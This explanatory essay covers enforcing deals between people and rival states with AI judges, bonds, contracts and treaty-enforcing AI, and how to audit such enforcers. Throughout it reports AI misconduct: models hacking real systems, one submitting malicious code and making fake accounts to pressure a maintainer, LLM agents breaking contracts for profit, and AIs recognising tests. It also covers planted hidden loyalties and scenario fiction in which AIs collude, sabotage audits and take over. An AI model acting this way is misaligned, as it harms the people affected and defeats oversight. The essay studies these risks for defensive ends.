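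A test like this can show whether a judge ignores the parties' politics when politics is irrelevant. But in a moral trade, the parties' views are part of what the judge has to interpret. If Victoria and a farmer disagree about whether a new kind of cage is cruel, the judge can't apply the word "cruel" without considering their moral views, because they disagree about what it covers.

Asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "cruel" would tend to favour whichever side was closer to majority opinion. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen make a related objection to AI in the courts, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). They argue that AI replaces a judge's own decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say, biases included. The parties could instead tell the model to work out what they meant, and give it their answers to a few hundred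 test cases before they sign. Where their answers conflict, they have not agreed on what the promise covers, and they would need to settle the point themselves or leave it out of the deal.

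## Making a breach costly

An AI judge can rule that Rebecca broke her promise to give $1,000 to Oxfam, but she can ignore the ruling if it has no consequences for her. If she and Christopher each left a bond with an arbiter, the arbiter can keep hers. The arbiter needs control only over the money it already holds, which is often enough for private deals.

The parties have to decide where a forfeited bond goes, and in a moral trade this affects how large the bond must be. In the earlier example, Rebecca values $1,000 for gun rights at 10, for Oxfam at 6 and for gun control at −10, so she gains 4 by breaking the deal. Suppose the arbiter always catches a breach, and Rebecca would otherwise give the bond money to the gun rights charity. If the arbiter burns a forfeited bond, $400 is enough to deter her. If the money goes to Oxfam, she minds losing it much less, so the bond has to be $1,000.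 If it goes to the gun control charity, $200 is enough, because she loses the money and her opponents gain it. But sending the money there also gives Christopher a reason to accuse her falsely.

Escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet, such as the tradeable claim to a share of some stars that Forethought imagines the US government one day giving every citizen. The courts may not help either, because in most common-law countries they generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that hasn't been made. Between great powers, the stronger side might seize the bonds.

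### Machines that bind their owners

A country could instead install a self-commitment device, a system that holds it to a deal or to a promised retaliation. Retaliation usually hurts the side that carries it out, so a government may prefer to give in once its threat has failed to deter a breach. A rival who expects this has little to fear. A machine that retaliates automatically removes the government's option to give in.

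Forethought compares an AI that punishes treaty breaches to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The AI could fit its response to the size of the breach. That matters when a rival cheats in small steps, since few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over 2 percent more robots than the treaty allows.

Such a device would also help Fearon's gunslingers, because a machine that survived the first attack could shoot back after its owner was dead. In the repeated game, this lowers W, the amount a cheat gets each year after putting its victim out of action. If W falls far enough, patient players can sustain cooperation again.

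Automatic retaliation could also turn a mistake into a war. Suppose inspectors catch two breaches in three, so the penalty must be at least 1.5 times the gain from cheating. One country's device wrongly detects a breach worth 1 and imposes a penalty of 1.5. The other country's device treats this as an unprovoked attack and responds with a penalty of 2.25. If neither stops, the tenth penalty is almost 58. The two sides could prevent this by making both devices obey the same judge, so that each could tell an authorised penalty from an attack. The judge wouldn't need forces of its own, but both sides would have to trust its rulings.

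Forethought also suggests that each country give an AI system the terms of the deal and the means to do serious damage within that country if its government breaks them. The threatened damage is like a bond that grows with the country's wealth, so today's wealth doesn't limit its size. But the country would have years to look for a way to switch the system off, so the system would have to treat any attempt to disable it as a breach.

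The other country also has to believe that the device works. Bostrom and Shulman note that an enforcement bot may be easier to set up for internal use than to share with a rival, because a government can trust the people who built it. The rival has no such trust and may struggle to verify what the device will do, as Forethought warns. The device also poses a moral risk, since a machine that can guarantee retaliation could also guarantee that an extortionist's threat is carried out.

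### Putting the treaty in charge of the weapons

The United States and China could jointly build a separate military controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce their agreement. If either country broke the agreement, this joint force would act against that country.

A joint force wouldn't need to be stronger than both countries combined, since the injured side would presumably fight alongside it. If each country has a strength of 100 and a secret build-up takes one of them to 150, a joint force of 50 restores the balance. But it would have to keep growing as the two countries' own forces grew, and both countries would have to keep supplying it.

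Forethought argues that this has never been feasible with people in command because an enforcer that strong would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. It thinks AI could help because the two countries would design the controlling systems together, and could in principle make the systems' motives easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. The main argument against such a force would still be that someone could seize it. Bostrom and Shulman think any autonomous AI army should be controlled jointly by several groups, with active measures to prevent a coup.

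William MacAskill describes an alternative in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The two countries would build the treaty into all their military and police AIs. These systems would obey the treaty, consult a central treaty AI when its meaning was unclear, and stop anyone from building armed AI that wasn't loyal to the treaty. Copies of the treaty AI in many places would protect it from destruction.

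If a government ordered an attack that the treaty forbade, its own forces would refuse and try to stop anyone else from carrying it out. Breaches would mostly fail, so there would be less to punish. There would also be no separate army for anyone to capture.

In exchange, inspectors have to check every armed AI system in both countries, rather than only the machines of a joint force. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to understand a model's goals from its internal workings. Missing a few disloyal robots might not matter, because they would have to defeat their own country's other forces as well as the rival's. A hidden factory producing thousands of them would be much more serious. The plan also does nothing about human soldiers, so it works best in a world where few people still carry weapons.

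### Leaving less to gain from cheating

Bonds and armies deter cheating by penalizing it. Two countries can also make cheating less rewarding by merging some of what they do. Forethought's example is the European Union, whose early members gradually merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many later shared a currency. One explicit aim was to make members so dependent on each other that war became harder to imagine. A member that leaves has to rebuild what it used to share, though a determined country can still leave, as Britain did in 2020.

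Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, apply the idea to AI. They think disarmament is a poor precedent for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. Sharing would be nearly free, because a model is computer code and both countries can use the same one. But neither could trust a simple promise to share, since the other might keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

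They therefore propose that the two governments set up the best AI laboratory in the world and put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would hire leading researchers from both countries and train a single base model, then tune one version for each country. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise one country might run 10,000 times as many copies of its model as the other.

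Under this arrangement, neither government would hold power over the other. A country that left it would start level with the other, since both would already have the latest model. This greatly reduces the reward for an open breach.

A secret breach is harder to deal with. A hidden national laboratory could use everything the joint one learned and add its own discoveries, so it might need only a small improvement to get ahead. Goldstein and Salib say the plan protects both countries for as long as the joint laboratory stays at the frontier. The joint laboratory is more likely to stay there if it has most of the world's computing power, and ensuring that it does again requires inspectors who can find hidden data centres.

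### A judge with nothing but a record book

Medieval merchants managed with much less. At the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, traders from distant cities dealt with strangers they might never meet again, and a judge at the fair had little hold over a merchant who had gone home. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a judge who only keeps records could still make honesty pay. Their system works like this:

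1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid fine.
2. If neither does, they trade.
3. If one cheats, the other can pay to complain. The judge works out what happened and orders the cheat to compensate the victim. Only traders who paid the fee in step 1 can complain, which gives them a reason to pay it.
4. The cheat is free to refuse. The judge then records the unpaid fine, and nobody deals honestly with that trader again.

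Suppose Rebecca makes the same kind of deal every year, each time with a new stranger. As before, an honest deal is worth 12 to her and cheating an honest partner is worth 16. The fee costs her 1, and there is a 50 percent chance each year that she will trade again. Her future deals are then worth 11 to her in total. If she cheats and the judge fines her the equivalent of 6, she will pay it, because refusing would cost her 11. But cheating and paying leaves her with 10 instead of 12, so she is better off being honest. More generally, if mutual cheating is worth 0, the fine F has to satisfy

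T − R ≤ F ≤ δ(R − Q)/(1 − δ),

where Q is the fee. A smaller fine doesn't deter cheating, and nobody would pay a larger one. The victim must also receive more than it costs to complain.

An AI judge could do this cheaply for millions of deals. The model assumes that the judge finds out who cheated, reports honestly and can recognise the same trader next year. The last condition may not hold for AI agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can start and delete agents at will, so the agents may never build up a lasting reputation. The judge would have to attach each agent's record to its owner.

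The threat also deters only those who want to keep trading, since someone who makes a single moral trade in a lifetime has nothing to lose from a bad record.

### Programs that read each other

Rebecca and Christopher might not need a judge if each could see in advance what the other would do. Suppose each hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Both submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pay Oxfam. Otherwise, pay my owner's charity."

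The programs match, so both pay Oxfam and each person gets 12. If Christopher submits anything else, Rebecca's program pays the gun rights charity, and the most he can get is 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium in a 2004 paper. Cooperation is stable even though they play only once and nobody punishes a breach afterwards.

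This version is fragile, because one extra comma would ruin the deal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a more flexible program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that if the maximum length is large enough, two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can act. No cheat can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only after proving that the other will too.

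Adam Kalai and colleagues extended the idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They showed that if two players can voluntarily adopt commitments that depend on each other's commitments, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the other does. The players can also use a shared lottery to choose between outcomes. The theorem assumes that both players know what each outcome is worth to both of them, that their commitments can respond correctly to each other, and that neither player can back out. The commitments could be computer programs, company bylaws or national constitutions.

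The theorem allows unfair deals as well as fair ones, so being able to commit doesn't settle which deal Rebecca and Christopher will choose. They could get 12 each, but they could also end up with a lottery in which he always pays Oxfam and she pays the gun rights charity three times out of four. On average, that lottery is worth 15 to her and 0 to him, which is what he would get with no deal.

Assadi doubts that future AI systems will be able to prove their intentions by sharing their code. If they resemble today's neural networks, he argues, their "code" may be little more transparent to them than our brains are to us. A rival could have all of a model's billions of numbers and still not know whether the model would keep a promise. One possible reply, he notes, is that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more readable so they can cooperate better.

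A simpler answer is for an unreadable AI to write a short, readable program and let that program act. This works better for a promise to donate than for a promise about cruelty, which would be hard to put into a short program. Either way, the other side needs proof that the program it read is the one that will run. Remote attestation, which Victoria could use to check the software reading Paul's shopping records, might provide that proof.

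The reader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Christopher's program predicts whether Rebecca's will keep the deal, and pays Oxfam only if it expects her to. His payment is worth 16 to her, because it sends $1,000 to Oxfam and keeps it from the gun control charity. If the prediction is right with probability *a*, honesty pays when

(2*a* − 1) × 16 ≥ 4,

so an accuracy of 62.5 percent is enough. The condition has the same form as the one for a bond, with his payment taking the place of the bond.

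Language models had passed that level by 2025, at least on an easier task. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on putting program equilibrium into practice, proposes using language models to interpret other agents' programs approximately.

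Those 239 programs came from a public library, and most of their authors had no reason to disguise them. In a separate experiment, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested agents instructed to deceive their opponents. These agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but didn't do much better than the agents they played against. In a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where successful types became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over the population and remain stable. In a harder game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both.

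Partial knowledge can also help. Programs that know nothing about each other face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* found in simulations that programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other.

### Contracts among AI agents

In 2022, before language models could negotiate reliably, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell) tested contracts among simple agents that learned by trial and error. In its prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The agents could sign a contract under which an agent that cheats a cooperating partner gives that partner 1.5. The cheater then loses 1.5, more than the 1 it would lose by cooperating, so both agents do better by signing and keeping the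 deal.

With contracts of this kind, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the best joint result in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, agents ate apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a nearby river, and contracts let them pay each other to clean. Standard training worked less well in this game with four or eight agents, but Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first letting the agents practise under random contracts.

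They also proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, self-interested agents will always reach the highest total reward. The proof assumes that everyone can see the state of the game and only one agent proposes contracts. That agent keeps all the gains, while the others end up no better off than without a deal. If several agents can make proposals, the result may not hold. The theorem also assumes that agents can transfer reward to one another unit for unit, which is often impossible in moral trade. Victoria can pay Paul, but she can't give him some of the value she sees in fewer animals suffering.

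*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games where each player could gain at the others' expense by not cooperating. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. On the scale below, 0 percent is the payoff when no one cooperates and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone does.

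| Arrangement | What the models could do | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Play once | 7% |
| Reputation | See how new partners had behaved before | 23–32% |
| Repetition | Keep playing the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | Let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A mediator might cooperate on its users' behalf if every player used it, and cheat otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common. Cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 percent with repetition, mediators or contracts, but almost disappeared without any of the three. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

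The poor result for reputation doesn't necessarily count against the medieval judge, because nobody in the experiment ruled on who was at fault and a cheat couldn't clear its name by paying a fine. The models did worst when they had the fullest records, which included how their partners' past partners had behaved. Without a ruling, a model that had punished a cheat could look like a cheat itself, and a judge could clear up that kind of confusion.

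Wyse and colleagues tested agreements that the models had to write themselves. Two players crossed a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One began with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. In the basic version, a player could promise to pay for a partner's later moves and then refuse.

The researchers then let the players negotiate binding contracts. In one version, an AI judge turned the agreement into code that moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip immediately had its score cut to zero. In another, the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. The players cooperated better with contracts than with ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly when one player could finish alone and the other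 needed help. Another type of contract let the weaker player offer some of its final points in return for help, much as a side payment can save a moral trade that would otherwise fail.

In most of these experiments, the software carried out the contract, so the agents couldn't back out. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), they could. Pairs of language models negotiated a supply contract and then carried it out over several rounds. They agreed on efficient terms when conditions were predictable. Under high uncertainty, they often chose terms that they couldn't meet or that didn't benefit both sides, and did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

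## Whether rivals could trust the enforcer

In most experiments with contracts among AI agents, the researchers supplied the software that enforced the deal, and the agents had no reason to think it favoured one of them. Two rival governments have no such neutral supplier. If they build a treaty bot, each has to worry that the other has given the bot a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve one party against its stated purpose. The bot could then overlook that party's breaches and punish the other party for nothing.

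How much of this risk a country should accept depends on what it could expect without a deal. In Forethought's example of two countries dividing 10,000 units of resources, the even split is worth 3.70 to each, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. Suppose a country would win with probability *w*, and there is a probability *s* that the enforcer secretly works for its rival and will leave it with the loser's share. It should sign if

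(1 − *s*) × 3.70 ≥ 4*w*.

A country with even odds of winning can accept a 46 percent chance that the enforcer is disloyal. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning can accept less than 3 percent, while its rival, with a 10 percent chance, could accept 89 percent. The stronger side therefore needs much better evidence that the enforcer is loyal. Both sides need better evidence if a disloyal enforcer might destroy them rather than leave them poor. If a country scores its own destruction at −10, the limit at even odds falls from 46 percent to 12 percent.

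### Who should build it

Bostrom and Shulman suggest two ways to build a treaty bot that both sides could trust. One is for them to build it together and make it understandable to both. This fails if either side cannot spot a "Trojan horse" (a harmful function hidden in harmless-looking software) or a subtle weakness that the other has introduced.

The other way is for the less skilled side to design the bot and the more skilled side to inspect it. The designers don't have to look for tricks, because they wrote everything themselves, and the inspectors are skilled enough to find any the designers planted. This fails if the less skilled side can't design a capable enough bot.

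Invented scores can show when each method works. Suppose the United States has a skill of 10, building the enforcer takes a skill of 7, and a country can find tricks planted by a rival up to 1 point more skilled. If China's skill is 9.5, the two can build the enforcer together. If it is 8, China would miss some American tricks, but it could design the enforcer itself and let the Americans inspect it. If it is 5, neither method works. A country that expects to fall far behind therefore has a reason to get the enforcer built while it can still take part.

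Having the stronger side inspect also fits the earlier arithmetic, since that side needs the most reassurance. But if Chinese engineers accidentally left a security flaw in the bot, the American inspectors might find it and keep quiet so they could exploit it later. China would have to catch its own mistakes or get help from a third country it trusted.

### A program that fooled its readers

Assadi doubts that adversaries can safely work together on such a project, and gives an example from nuclear arms control. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, its organiser, the computer engineer Scott Craver, set a problem with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security nonprofit. Contestants had to write a program that compared measurements of an object with those of a real warhead and reported only whether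 they matched, so that inspectors wouldn't learn the warhead's secrets. They also had to hide a flaw in the code that would make it accept fakes.

Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) mentions more than 40 entries. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* reports that Craver called the winning program, by Linus Åkesson, "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The program misbehaved under realistic conditions that a cheating country could arrange, so that country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

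The contest doesn't show how often careful inspectors would miss such a trick. The judges rewarded code for looking innocent, and treaty inspectors would have far more time to test it. But the prize was only $1,000, and a government could assign hundreds of people to hiding a trick. The program was also tiny compared with the software an AI enforcer would need. NTI said that arms control had no standards for writing or reviewing such code, and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

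### What a proof can cover

Formal verification would be a much stronger check than reading the code. It produces a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, and a computer can check that proof. Each country could run its own proof checker, so it wouldn't matter who wrote the proof.

Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Rivals could use such proofs for the ordinary software around an enforcer, such as the code that checks signatures or releases a bond.

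Like a zero-knowledge proof, a formal proof about a program covers only what someone thought to specify. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but not that they give the right answer. Assadi relays a similar point from the researcher Lennart Heim, that the winning trick might not have worked in a language designed for formal verification, but that one side could still mislead the other about what a jointly written program does. For instance, a proof that a program accepts any object within 5 percent of the reference measurement doesn't show that 5 percent is strict enough to exclude fakes.

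Proofs help even less with a neural network's aims. Engineers could prove that a computer runs the agreed network correctly, but the network's aims come from training and aren't written in its code. Nobody knows how to turn "enforces the treaty without favouring China" into an exact statement about the network's billions of numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, explains that developers can write down the goals they want and train an AI to adopt them, but can't check whether it has. The AI might be following them only for now, as a way to get something else.

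### Searching for hidden aims

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, including exploiting that system's errors. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that it might have a hidden aim. Three of them found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Inspectors of an AI that enforces a treaty should insist on the same access as the successful teams.

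AI auditors did worse on their own. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent found the cause of the same model's odd behaviour in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has planted a hidden loyalty in the enforcer. If an audit would find such a loyalty 75 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the government's estimate to 2.7 percent. That is about the highest risk that the country with a 90 percent chance of winning could accept. If the audit would find a loyalty only 42 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 6 percent, and that country should refuse to sign.

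Even 75 percent may be optimistic, since it comes from four teams and one model. A rival government would presumably also train its model thoroughly not to confess, and in AuditBench such training made hidden behaviours harder to find.

The AI might also be loyal to a small group rather than a country. In *AI 2027*, some executives realise they could secretly train their company's AI to obey such a group while it appeared to serve everyone else. A government would therefore have to audit its own engineers' work as well as its rival's.

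### Keeping the aims from drifting

An enforcer that starts with the agreed aims may not keep them. The parties can store its original software, but a working enforcer has to learn about new weapons and new ways to cheat, and learning changes it. Forethought points out in *AGI and Lock-in* that people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If an AI's values are like that too, new experiences could shift them.

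A judge restored from storage can settle the hardest cases, but other AI systems have to do the routine work. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several safeguards for those systems, but each has a weakness when the parties are rivals.

| Safeguard | How it works | Weakness in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | A system returns to a tested state after each short task | Long investigations need a memory |
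| Supervision | Copies that have learned less check the work of those that have learned more | Supervisors may not understand a new kind of cheating |
| Majority vote | Copies with different experiences judge the same case | Every copy may share a planted loyalty |
| Loyalty tests | Testers simulate crises and watch what the system does | The system may realise that it is in a test |

Voting works well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is less than 1 percent. But if somebody planted a loyalty in the original, all five copies will inherit it and vote the same way.

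Loyalty tests can include far more crises than the system would meet in real life. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the system could notice any clue that gave a test away. But some situations are impossible to simulate. A system with a secretly planted loyalty could behave well until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. Whoever planted the loyalty would know the factors, while the testers might need longer than the age of the universe to find them.

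Forethought suggests supervising a system more closely whenever it meets something the testers couldn't have produced. Testers could also examine the system's internal computations. If it seems to be working out whether it is in a test, that is a warning sign. With good enough tools, they could make it believe a test was real and see what it did.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within if it wanted to, but this seems harder for two rivals. An institution could keep its testers as capable as the system they test by never building a more capable system. But a frozen enforcer would soon be easy to fool unless the treaty also limited the two countries' own AI. The parties would otherwise have to upgrade it regularly, and each upgrade would be another chance to plant something in it.

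### What developers and outsiders can check today

Developers don't always know what their own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models being tested for hacking ability broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did. An enforcer that discounted such evidence could treat a real crisis as an exercise.

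Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests but missed a set that contained the fourth break-in. It found that set in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside inspection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately,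 that such an attack would be harmful. Asking an AI how it would act as an enforcer is therefore a poor way to find out.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real case. These incidents all come from hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI would behave this way in ordinary use.

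Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from harmful aims in the company's models is low. It considers it very unlikely that severely harmful, undetected aims affect a model's behaviour across the board, and it rates the risk from deliberately planted aims as low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

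That reason for reassurance wouldn't apply to an AI that enforces a treaty. Today's models seemed safe because they lacked certain abilities, and an enforcer would need those abilities to police two great powers.

### How much outsiders get to see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR has since gained much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does (Akinai 2026). It also gave them company computers and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses, but it can remove confidential details.

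Those removals can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It could also disagree with the company, as it did in part in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

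Other developers have also begun to accept outside inspectors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so competitors have accepted the same inspector. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, that can publish independently but may have to delay or redact what they write. All of these companies are American, though, and none has to fear that the inspector works for an enemy state.

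The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

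Two rival governments could avoid some of these problems by each sending their own inspectors. The treaty could make it a breach to withdraw the inspectors' access. Agreeing on redactions would be harder, because the details that best show whether an AI is trustworthy may also help a rival build a better one.

### When the AI systems write the treaty

A government may need its own AI to help design or inspect an enforcer, and that AI may have goals that differ from the government's. In both endings of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a treaty bot called Consensus-1.

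In the ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese AI systems secretly have aims of their own. They propose replacing themselves with a single successor programmed to want both countries to flourish. The two countries switch their chips over to it under international monitoring. But the two original AI systems, which would rather make a deal than fight each other, have designed it as a compromise between their own aims, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

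In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, serves its overseers, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, doesn't care about China. It secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a popular peace treaty as a decoy and design Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and their private deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Two years later, China's AI systems help bring down its government.

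Bostrom and Shulman's joint construction, in which each country's AI helps build the enforcer, protects each country from being tricked by the other. It doesn't protect a country whose own AI is disloyal, because the two AIs may have more in common with each other than with the governments they work for. Each government has to be able to trust its own AI before it can trust an enforcer that AI helped build.

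The Americans in the story do try to warn China that DeepCent-2 is disloyal. They offer to prove it if they can examine its weights, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run on its own computers. Older Chinese models run the tests and DeepCent-2 passes, so the Americans say that it may have sabotaged them. They are right that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, but they have no evidence that would convince China.

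In a follow-up story, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American AI systems audit each other. The disloyal one has edited its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious about the honest one. Human experts can't be sure which to believe. Later, one loyal and two disloyal systems design another Consensus-1. This one is an impartial arbiter, but the deal it enforces gives the disloyal systems three-quarters of space.

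These are invented stories, so they show how joint design could go wrong but not how likely that is. But *AI 2027* says that designing such an enforcer, though impossible today, will be easy once people can reliably give a superintelligence the aims they choose, since they could then give it a treaty to follow. Monitoring the switch to the new system would be the difficult part. If a country backed out when the new system ran 30 percent of its infrastructure, it would have to fight that 30 percent as well as its rival.

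The same scenario describes a possible way to catch a disloyal assistant. Researchers take saved copies of a suspect model from different weeks, isolate them from one another and ask each the same detailed questions about its work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict each other. Governments could use this method on the AIs that design a treaty bot, though it wouldn't expose copies that had prepared the same lies in advance.

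### Whether AI could be easier to read than people

Governments already rely on generals and diplomats whose motives they can't inspect. Forethought admitted in 2023 that people knew even less about predicting and controlling advanced AI, but it gave reasons to think this could change. Besides doing their jobs, most people want status, comfort or survival, whereas developers who understood training well enough might build an AI that cared about little except its task. They could also put the AI through any number of simulated crises and examine its internal computations as it responded.

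*AGI and Lock-in* describes a thought experiment in which investigators have unlimited digital copies of a person. They could hold thousands of conversations with different copies, some relaxed and some under great stress. They could also leave some copies in strange surroundings for years and watch their brain activity for signs of lying. The investigators would probably come to understand the person's motives extremely well. They could test an AI enforcer in a similar way, as long as doing so wasn't cruel to it.

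A team at OpenAI did a lot of work to understand in detail how a small part of one neural network operates. People could never cover a large network at that rate, but many copies of a human-level AI might. Forethought thinks an institution could probably get highly transparent AI eventually if it chose its designs partly for readability and spent heavily on analysis. The institution would first need AI analysts it could trust, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

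Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn that opaque AI systems could lie better than people can. They add that even if the experts who built an AI could show that it was honest, other people might not believe them.

The suggested answer is a chain of trust. American leaders would rely on American experts and Chinese leaders on Chinese experts, and each group would examine the enforcer separately. If both approved it, neither government would have to take the other's word. But this works only if each country's experts are good enough to find whatever the other might have hidden.

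## What enforced trade could gain, and what it would leave unsolved

If the experts on both sides approve an enforcer and it works, how much people gain from it depends on what they want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible. The majority wants a wonderful civilisation of a fairly familiar kind, and one galaxy has plenty of room for that. So the majority gets the Milky Way, the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy, and each group gets a future it considers close to the best possible. In a forum post about the essay, MacAskill gives another version, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

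Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose an even more lopsided split. They expect that people could one day create digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. For example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A total utilitarian would want these minds to have all the resources, while most people would want humans to have them. If humans got 0.01 percent and the digital minds got the rest, the utilitarian would rate the result about 99.99 percent as good as the ideal. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary person might rate it at 90 percent or more, because 0.01 percent of such a future would still be vastly more than humanity has today.

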